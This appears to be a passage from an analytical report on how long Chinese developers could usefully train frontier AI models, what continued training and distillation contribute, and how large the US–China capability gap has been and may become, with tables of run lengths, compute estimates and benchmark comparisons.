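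| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | No | 6.5 months |

The estimate in the third row was later revised to 8.6 months, almost entirely because the estimate of algorithmic progress changed. In 2022 the best available measurement of that progress was for image recognition, a 44-fold improvement over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Sevilla and colleagues already suspected that this was too low for language models. Their hardware figure, 1.32-fold a year, was close to the later one.

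Rising budgets shorten the run if the developer has to buy all its chips at the start, because it could afford more chips by waiting. Epoch AI left budgets out of the 8.6-month estimate because it thinks a developer can, with some engineering work, add new chips to a run in progress. The developer then has no reason to wait for a larger budget, but it still has a reason to wait for better algorithms, because it largely fixes the algorithms at the start. If many chips arrive late in a run, most of the computation uses an old method. This is why the version with growing budgets and added chips gives 10.2 months rather than 1.2 years. With threefold algorithmic progress, 1.35-fold hardware progress and training budgets growing 3.5-fold a year, the same formula gives about 6.4 months. A Chinese developer whose supply of chips grows slowly would be closer to 8.6 months.

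The limit is also gradual, so a Chinese developer with good reason to train for a year gives up very little by doing so. In the basic version, a four-month run gets about 80% as much useful compute as the best run, and a one-year run gets 94%. The loss becomes serious only after that, with 70% at 18 months and 46% at two years.

### A target that keeps moving

Epoch AI's limit concerns how to get the most from a budget by a deadline. A developer trying to keep up with the world's largest training runs has a different problem, because the longer its own run takes, the larger those runs will be by the time it finishes.

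Suppose a developer has a cluster of fixed size and starts training today. Its total compute is proportional to the length of the run, t. Meanwhile the largest runs grow at a continuous rate r, so by the end they are larger by a factor of exp(rt). The size of the developer's run relative to the frontier is therefore proportional to:

**t × exp(−rt)**

This rises at first, peaks at t = 1/r and then falls. With fivefold annual growth, r is the natural logarithm of 5, or 1.61, and the peak comes at 7.5 months. Relative to the frontier, a run of that length is 17% larger than a four-month run, while a one-year run is only 3% larger than a four-month run. After two years the developer has done six times as much computation as in four months, but the frontier has grown 25-fold, so the run is 41% as large relative to the frontier as a four-month run.

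Across Epoch AI's four- to sixfold range for recent growth, the best run lasts between 6.7 and 8.7 months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason to expect growth slower than fivefold. Larger clusters take longer to plan and build, so leading developers may keep up fivefold growth for only a year or two, by giving a larger share of their compute to training. At threefold growth, the best run lasts 10.9 months and gains 45% over a four-month run.

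A developer can also add chips during the run. If its cluster grows at a continuous rate c, the relative size of the run becomes (exp(ct) − 1)/c × exp(−rt), which peaks at t = ln(r/(r − c))/c. The table compares a fixed cluster, one that grows by a third a year (like China's total stock in 2027), and one that doubles every year.

| Growth of the largest runs | Developer's cluster | Best length | Gain over a four-month run | Two-year run compared with a four-month run |
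|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | Fixed | 7.5 months | 17% | 41% |
| 5× a year | Grows by a third a year | 8.2 months | 23% | 53% |
| 5× a year | Doubles every year | 9.8 months | 35% | 79% |
| 3× a year | Fixed | 10.9 months | 45% | 96% |
| 3× a year | Grows by a third a year | 12.7 months | 59% | 124% |
| 3× a year | Doubles every year | 17.3 months | 95% | 185% |

The last row is the best case for long runs. If frontier growth slows to threefold and a Chinese developer doubles its cluster every year, it can almost double the relative size of its run by training for nearly a year and a half. If its cluster grew as fast as the frontier, a longer run would always be relatively larger. VNET plans to roughly triple its campus by late 2027, so one site could briefly match that growth if it can get the chips.

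The largest plausible Chinese run of 2027 without state help is about 10²⁷ FLOP over 120 days. If it started at the beginning of January, it would end around the start of May at 27% of the frontier's size on the threefold trend, or 11% on the fivefold trend. Training for 8.6 months on the same chips would bring the total to 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and end in September. By then the run would be 38% of the frontier's size on the threefold trend but only 12% on the fivefold trend, a gain that hardly justifies the extra months.

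### Starting earlier or finishing later

These gains are small because the developer finishes later. A developer that can start earlier and finish on the same date gains much more. A run matching the threefold projection for mid-2028 would need 3.8 million H100e for 120 days at 35% utilisation, nearly China's whole stock. Spread over 8.6 months, it would need 1.75 million, just under half. The longer run would still be a national project, but it is far more plausible.

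To finish by mid-2028, the run would have to start in October 2027 with the chips already in place. The equivalent run for mid-2027 needs 575,000 H100e and would have had to start in October 2026. No known Chinese site had even a quarter of that number.

Starting early also commits the developer to its algorithms 4.6 months sooner than a four-month run would, which FLOP figures do not reflect. If algorithms improve threefold a year, this makes each operation about a third less valuable. The longer run's 2.15 times as much compute is then the equivalent of only about 40% more. The actual loss should be somewhat smaller, because a developer can adopt some improvements during training.

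### Do developers actually choose run lengths this way?

*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a 2023 post by a participant in a mentorship programme run by Epoch AI researchers and Harvard students, tested the model against past training runs. Of the 746 runs it started with, 95 had enough data to use. It found little sign that developers were weighing longer runs against waiting for better hardware. The average run used a chip that was 2.54 years out of date, which roughly halved the computing power per dollar. Longer runs got more FLOP per dollar, so most developers could have gained by training for longer. People connected with EleutherAI, an open research group, said they did not plan around future hardware because they could not predict it.

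According to the post, chips also improve in jumps, so a developer that waits two months usually finds the same chips on sale. Epoch AI's recent data support this, since performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. On the other hand, chips keep their value after a run ends, so buying a large cluster shortly before a deadline is less wasteful than the model implies, which favours shorter runs.

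This is good evidence that the model does not describe how developers make decisions, and the post puts more than 95% confidence on that conclusion. But it only slightly weakens the model as an upper limit on run length, because a developer that cares about releasing early will choose a shorter run than one that cares only about compute per dollar. Sevilla and colleagues also argue that the limit holds even if developers calculate nothing. If many of them start runs at different times, the developer with the most compute at any moment will tend to be one whose run was close to the best length.

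The longest run in the post's data took 180 days. This ruled out only the strictest version of the limit, which was 5.4 months under the algorithmic estimates current at the time. The post suggested a limit of roughly six months for runs before 2030.

The model is less likely to hold for a Chinese developer than for the developers in these data. A Chinese developer may be limited by chips rather than money, in which case maximising compute per dollar is the wrong goal. Once it owns a cluster and cannot buy a better one, waiting will not improve its hardware, so algorithmic progress is the only reason to delay a run.

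### If Chinese hardware improves more slowly

Slower hardware progress favors longer runs, because a developer loses less by committing to the chips it has. The effect is limited because algorithms account for most of g. With no hardware progress and threefold algorithmic progress, the best run lasts 10.9 months instead of 8.6. Even if Chinese chip prices rose by 20% every year and the chips did not improve, the best run would last only 13 months.

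Much longer runs would make sense only if algorithms, as well as hardware, improved more slowly. If algorithms improved only twofold a year and hardware not at all, the longest worthwhile run would be 17 months. Epoch AI similarly says that runs could exceed a year if developers expect hardware and algorithms to improve more slowly than they have so far.

Chinese hardware may not be improving slowly. Blablová and Rahman found Chinese chips behind on every measure they compared, including the links between chips, but catching up. On Huawei's roadmap, computing power per chip rises about sevenfold from the 950DT in late 2026 to the 980 in 2029. Since memory limits production, computing power per gigabyte of memory is a better measure of what China can get from its supply. That rises about 2.7-fold over the three years, or about 1.4-fold a year, which is close to the Western rate for performance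 per dollar. The specifications for the later chips are preliminary, so the rate is uncertain.

A Chinese developer with enough 950DTs for a training run should use them rather than wait for the 960DT, the next chip on Huawei's roadmap. The 960DT is twice as fast, but it needs so much more memory that Huawei can make far fewer of them. If the developer could get as many 960DTs as 950DTs by waiting three months, any run that would take more than six months on 950DTs would finish sooner.

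Slower Chinese progress changes how a Chinese developer should use its chips to meet a deadline, but it does not slow the frontier. The peak in the moving-target calculation depends on how fast the largest runs grow elsewhere.

### Continuing from an earlier model

Developers can keep training a finished model, perhaps after making it larger, instead of starting the next one from random parameters. If nothing were lost in the process, a Chinese developer could spread one very long run over several generations of models and release each one along the way.

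Developers already do this for specialised models. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a programming model built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Its developers trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large dataset made up mostly of code, then used reinforcement learning. They also tested three amounts of compute for the extra training on a smaller Qwen model and found that the benefits carried over into reinforcement learning. By starting from Kimi K2.5, they benefited from the compute Moonshot had used without having to repeat its training. Chinese companies can reuse one another's published models in the same way, which pools some of their compute without any government having to collect the chips.

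OpenAI Five is the best-documented attempt to accumulate compute in one model while repeatedly changing it. OpenAI trained it from June 2018 to April 2019. About every two weeks, the researchers changed the game version, the inputs or the network, and adjusted the old parameters so that the new version would play as well as the old one. They called this surgery and performed it more than 20 times. Berner and colleagues estimate that retraining from scratch after each major change would have taken 40 months instead of 10.

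OpenAI then trained a new system, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Rerun used about 20% as much compute as the original and won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The original had levelled off at a lower skill, while Rerun was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it. Most of the original compute had gone into finding out how to train the system, and little of it had lasting value in the trained parameters. OpenAI Five is very different from a language model, and its design changed unusually often, but the result suggests that a developer should discount the compute spent on earlier generations when adding it to the total.

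Smaller experiments give mixed results. *μpscaling small models* (2026) compares widening a trained network with training the wide version from scratch, and includes the compute used to train the original network. For two small networks and one image-recognition network, widening took 12%, 33% and 75% as much compute in total as training from scratch. But the largest of the three from-scratch runs used less than 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about one two-billionth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

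The savings seem to shrink as models get larger. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) concludes that converting a dense model into a mixture of experts beats training from scratch only when the original model is small or has had little training. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) finds a similar pattern when developers enlarge a model by stacking copies of its layers. The enlarged model is ahead at first, but beyond a certain amount of further training, a model trained from scratch is more efficient. That point comes sooner for larger models and for models that have already had a lot of training, and any model near the frontier is both large and heavily trained.

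*Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) appears to contradict the other two papers but is compatible with them. It took versions of a model from different stages of training, enlarged each one and gave them all the same additional compute. The more training the original had received, the better the enlarged model performed, though the gain shrank for versions from the final stage of training, when developers gradually reduce the size of each adjustment. But the versions with more earlier training also had more compute in total, so the result shows that old compute has some value, not that it's worth as much as new compute.

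Even without any loss, accumulation would help a Chinese developer only moderately, because the leaders can do it too. If a developer has trained without a break on a cluster that doubles every year, all of its past training adds up to 4.8 times the compute of its last four months. For a leader whose compute grows fivefold a year, the multiple is 2.4, because most of its compute is recent. Full accumulation would therefore double the Chinese developer's compute relative to the leader's, or raise it by about 50% if the leader's compute grows threefold a year. The experiments suggest that the real benefit is considerably smaller, especially if developers keep changing their designs.

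### The longest known runs

No large language model with a published duration has come close to 8.6 months of training. The table lists the longest runs in Epoch AI's data and some of the largest. Epoch AI has published two compute estimates for Grok 3.

| Model | Developer | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five (2019) | OpenAI | 296, including 180 of training | 6.7 × 10²² |
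| Falcon-180B (2023) | Technology Innovation Institute, UAE | 180 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | Tsinghua University and BioMap | 163 | 6.2 × 10²³ |
| EXAONE 4.0 (2025) | LG, South Korea | 133 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023) | Google DeepMind | 100 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| PanGu-Σ (2023) | Huawei | 100 | 4.7 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI | 95 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 (2025) | xAI | 90 | 3.5–4.6 × 10²⁶ |
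| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta | 89 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The data also list a training time of 272 days for DreamerV3, a system that learns to play games. That training averaged only about 1% of one H100's peak speed, so it is weak evidence about keeping a large cluster running.

The longest training runs mostly belong to developers with modest clusters, as one would expect if they were using time to make up for a lack of chips. Falcon-180B trained for twice as long as Grok 3, but its cluster delivered roughly 1/200 of the computing power, so its total training compute was still only about 1/100 of Grok 3's. A Chinese group was willing to train xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, for more than five months in 2023.

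Training runs are getting longer. Epoch AI finds that run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year for frontier language models since 2020, and 1.2-fold a year for notable models of all kinds since 2010. It separately projects that frontier runs will reach a full year around March 2029. A nine-month Chinese run in 2027 would therefore be unusual, but not far ahead of the trend. The leading developers can also lengthen their runs, so any advantage a Chinese developer gains from a longer run lasts only while the leaders' runs are shorter.

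### What a long run costs

Hardware failures are not a strong argument against long runs. Half as many chips running for twice as long should have about as many total failures, and each failure stops fewer chips. The failure rate still has to be low enough for training to make progress. Sevilla and colleagues note that Meta could not train its OPT models for more than a day or two at a time on 128 machines, because so many failures needed manual repair.

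Design mistakes can waste more time in a longer run, because a developer may find after several months that it has to return to an earlier version and discard the work since then. OpenAI Five took 296 days to complete 180 days of training because of restarts and reversions. With the same proportion of lost time, a 240-day run on the VNET campus would take 13 months. This is a pessimistic case for a developer that copies a proven design, since OpenAI Five was experimental and LongCat-2.0 reportedly avoided any long reversion.

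A long run also ties up chips that the developer needs for other work, which Transformer gives as one reason why most companies had not attempted the very largest runs. A company that gives its best cluster to one run for nine months has fewer chips to serve its users and run experiments for its next model. It also learns from one large run in that time instead of two. Sevilla and colleagues add that uncertainty about future progress should push developers towards shorter runs, just as it makes investors reluctant to tie up money.

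Renting chips used to offer a way around the problem. A developer that rents can wait until shortly before its deadline, then train briefly on a very large number of new chips. Sevilla and colleagues exclude this case from their model. The November 2026 rule has made this approach much harder for Chinese companies. A nine-month run now needs chips that the developer can count on keeping, which in practice means chips inside China.

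Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can afford such a run more easily than startups such as Moonshot and Zhipu. If a startup trained for nine months and got a disappointing result, it might not have the money to try again.

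## Whether a smaller run can reach the same capability

Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier with far less compute. According to Epoch AI, every model to lead its capability index since 2023 has been American, but the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of only seven months. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The size of Chinese developers' largest training run may therefore be the wrong thing to measure.

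### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date. If a new method needs a third of the operations to reach the same performance, a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run with the new method has the same effective compute as a 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP run with the old one.

If algorithms improve threefold a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold in about 2.1 years (3^2.1 ≈ 10). The threefold projection puts the largest run of mid-2027 close to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer that never exceeded Grok 4's training compute, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, could therefore match that run's capability around the summer of 2029.

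The threefold rate also underlies the 8.6-month limit on run length, but it is less certain than its frequent use suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates that seem to agree. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold. Gundlach and colleagues found threefold.

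The post's author thinks the agreement is a coincidence. On this reading, the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues concerns the cost of running models, which falls mainly because developers distil large models into small ones. Amodei's estimate may include work that only stops utilisation from falling. If a company buys more chips, and utilisation drops from 60% to 40% before its engineers restore it to 60%, they could count the recovery as a 1.5-fold gain. Anyone who assumes constant utilisation and also includes that gain would count the same work twice.

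The objection to Epoch AI's estimate matters most for China. Some methods help more as runs get larger. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, beat its predecessor by more as scale increased. Suppose its advantage was ten times as large at 2025's scale as at 2018's. A developer that adopted it in 2018 and then did nothing but enlarge its runs would appear to have made tenfold algorithmic progress. A developer whose runs stayed the same size would get none of that gain.

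Apart from this effect, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, according to a guess in the post. Better training data adds to that. A small model called nanochat matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, and costs about 1/600 as much to train. Cheaper hardware accounts for roughly a factor of six, which leaves a 100-fold gain in seven years, or just under twofold a year. These figures are rough, because the post's author did the analysis quickly and has never trained a language model.

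| Improvement per year | Basis | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match 5 × 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Learning algorithms alone | 8.8 years |
| 1.9× | nanochat, without hardware gains | 3.5 years |
| 2.8× | Epoch AI's halving time | 2.2 years |
| 4× | Amodei's guess | 1.7 years |
| 6× | Illustrative high case | 1.3 years |

A follower can catch up with a known result much faster than any of these rates imply. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks within months. Epoch guesses that o1 used ten times as much, but calls that figure speculative. However, o1 was the first reasoning model, and learning to train such models brought much larger gains than most innovations do, so a follower cannot count on a similar opportunity every year.

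### The leaders use better algorithms too

If both sides adopt the same improvements, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. The smaller developer still reaches each level of capability eventually, because the frontier was itself ten times smaller not long ago. The delay depends on how fast the frontier's effective compute grows:

**lag in years = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly algorithmic gain × yearly growth in training compute)**

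Threefold algorithmic progress and fourfold growth in training compute together increase effective compute at the frontier 12-fold a year, so a tenfold gap corresponds to a lag of about 11 months. Epoch AI measured a lag of seven months, which corresponds to a gap of about fourfold. Chinese developers have therefore done somewhat better than a tenfold gap would predict. However, the tenfold figure is for total spending on compute, and the gap in final training runs may have been smaller.

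A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in what the models can do. When the frontier moves fast, even a large difference in compute amounts to only a few months.

### Inventing and copying

Epoch AI considered three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each closes the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than it helps the leaders.

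A shortage of compute encourages invention. DeepSeek developed a widely used reinforcement learning method and a form of attention (the part of a model that relates tokens to one another) that uses much less memory. A small developer can also take more risks with untested designs, because it loses less when a run fails.

But developers have to test their ideas, and some tests are informative only at large scale. For several years, developers trained models that were too large for the amount of text they used. They corrected this only in 2022, with Chinchilla scaling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction came late because the mistake mattered little until runs became very large, and because finding it required many large training runs.

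The leaders can also pay researchers more. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore thinks that compute-rich companies are more likely to find new methods faster.

Copying a method takes fewer resources than inventing it and can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leaders would keep improving during that time. The leaders can also copy, which is especially easy when Chinese companies publish their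 models.

The leading developers can now also use their best models to speed up their own research. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. This could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. Chinese developers get some of the benefit too, since Anthropic complains that they use American models as research tools.

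### What distillation can transfer

Distillation is the only method that clearly favours the follower, and it takes little data. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Even 100 billion tokens is only 0.3% of the text Meituan used to pre-train LongCat-2.0. Distillation therefore mostly improves post-training, and a developer still has to pre-train a good model first.

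DeepSeek's experiments distilling R1 into smaller Qwen models from Alibaba show how much of a model's ability survives in a smaller one. Of the benchmarks, AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
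| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled 7-billion-parameter model kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA. Epoch AI finds that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA.

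Tests across many subjects are a better guide to general ability. Olmo 3, an openly developed model, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its method, so sixfold is an upper bound on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's small models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled versions of larger ones, are further evidence that distillation helps. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models are worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it.

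Distillation is less useful for long tasks that a model learns by trial and error. For those, a developer probably needs its own practice environments and large-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation also gives the developer little chance of surpassing the model whose answers it copies.

### Allegations, denials and defences

By April 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. It has said the method uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions. Lin reports that in September Anthropic said it had disrupted further attempts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot.

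The US government has made the same accusation. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a statement on 8 September about "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation by Chinese developers. In November a joint report published by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models.

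Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, and denied that distillation was responsible. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* says several leading Chinese developers reject the claim that distillation explains their progress. They may be right even if they did collect the data. The American companies can see suspicious accounts on their own systems, but not how much the answers improved a rival's model.

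The next year should provide better evidence, because distillation is becoming harder. Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October, and American developers increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for distillation than the final answer. They can also withhold their best models from most customers, as Anthropic did by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If distillation cuts the compute needed to a third, losing it completely would add about five months to the lag at the growth rates used above. The full effect might be delayed, since Chinese developers can still use the answers they have already collected.

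### The measured gap

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can measure how long ago an American model reached the score of today's best Chinese model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and statistically estimates each model's ability from the tasks it solves. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the model on its own servers and included a programming test that it has not published. CAISI (2026) also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro.

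Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, combines a wide range of benchmarks into an index but does not express the gap in months. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of scores from LiveBench, another public ranking.

| Measure | Chinese model | Compared with | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Best at each time | American frontier | 7 months (range 4–14) |
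| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | American frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | Similar ability, 6 months later |
| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 points against 65 |
| LiveBench, September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Anthropic's best | 81.1 against 83.4 |

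The estimates in months are close to one another, and a gap of six to eight months best summarizes 2026. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of only four months since January. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but this figure compares open models with closed ones, not countries.

LiveBench gives the most optimistic picture for China. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the gap had fallen to 3%, from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. CAISI's results are a reason not to rely on one public benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 75% to GPT-5.5's 81% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, but 42% to GPT-5.5's 78% on the unpublished programming test. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in ability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished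 test.

One would expect this pattern if Chinese developers tuned their models to well-known benchmarks or distilled narrow skills, though the unpublished test may just be harder.

The gap is also wide in some specialised skills. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on a simulated attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It produced the most serious type of exploit in none of 41 tasks, while the best American models succeeded in about 20 of them.

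Rankings change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third on Artificial Analysis's index in July to ninth by mid-September, The Korea Times reports. The 18-point gap in November is partly due to new tests that Artificial Analysis had added, including one for made-up answers, on which Chinese models did slightly worse. The lag could grow to nine months if limits on distillation slow Chinese developers further, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware.

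### Forecasts of the gap

In *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*, Shen (2026) reports an exchange on X about when a Chinese model would equal Claude Fable 5, which many people considered the world's best model in June. Elon Musk said "probably" the first quarter of 2027. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, replied that it "won't take that long".

Both forecasts concern a fixed target. Adding the average seven-month lag to June 2026 gives January 2027, so Musk's forecast only requires Chinese developers to keep up their usual pace. It could come true even if the best American models of 2027 pull further ahead. Tang's forecast is bolder, and his company's next flagship is already late.

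Neither man is a neutral observer. Musk founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Tang had good reason to sound confident, because Zhipu's market value had risen from $7 billion when it went public in January to $65 billion in July, and the company was planning a second share listing. But in April Epoch AI had quoted him as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

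Anthropic argued in May that the United States might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it restricted both distillation and China's access to chips. If it did neither, Anthropic expected Chinese models to be only a few months behind. The company would gain commercially from both restrictions. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, accuses the company of ignoring evidence against its beliefs about the competition.

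Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but the lag formula gives a rough check. The table assumes that a Chinese developer uses 5–10% of the country's domestic chips for 120 days, that the largest runs grow three- to fourfold a year, and that algorithms improve threefold for everyone.

| Date | Gap in training compute | Lag without distillation | Lag if distillation saves threefold |
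|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 4.5–16× | 8–13 months | 2–8 months |
| Mid-2028 | 9–44× | 12–18 months | 6–13 months |

The lower half of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible for 2028 if distillation stops and developers depend on chips inside China. At these growth rates, a 24-month lead would require an 80- to 140-fold compute gap. Slower algorithmic progress would make that lead easier to reach. With twofold progress a year, the mid-2028 lag without distillation would be 15 to 22 months.

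These figures assume that a model's ability depends only on training compute, although the best models have often not been the ones trained with the most. They also assume that no Chinese developer gets much more than its current share of the chips. If the government put half the domestic stock into one run in 2028, the same formula would give a lag of only three to seven months, even without distillation.
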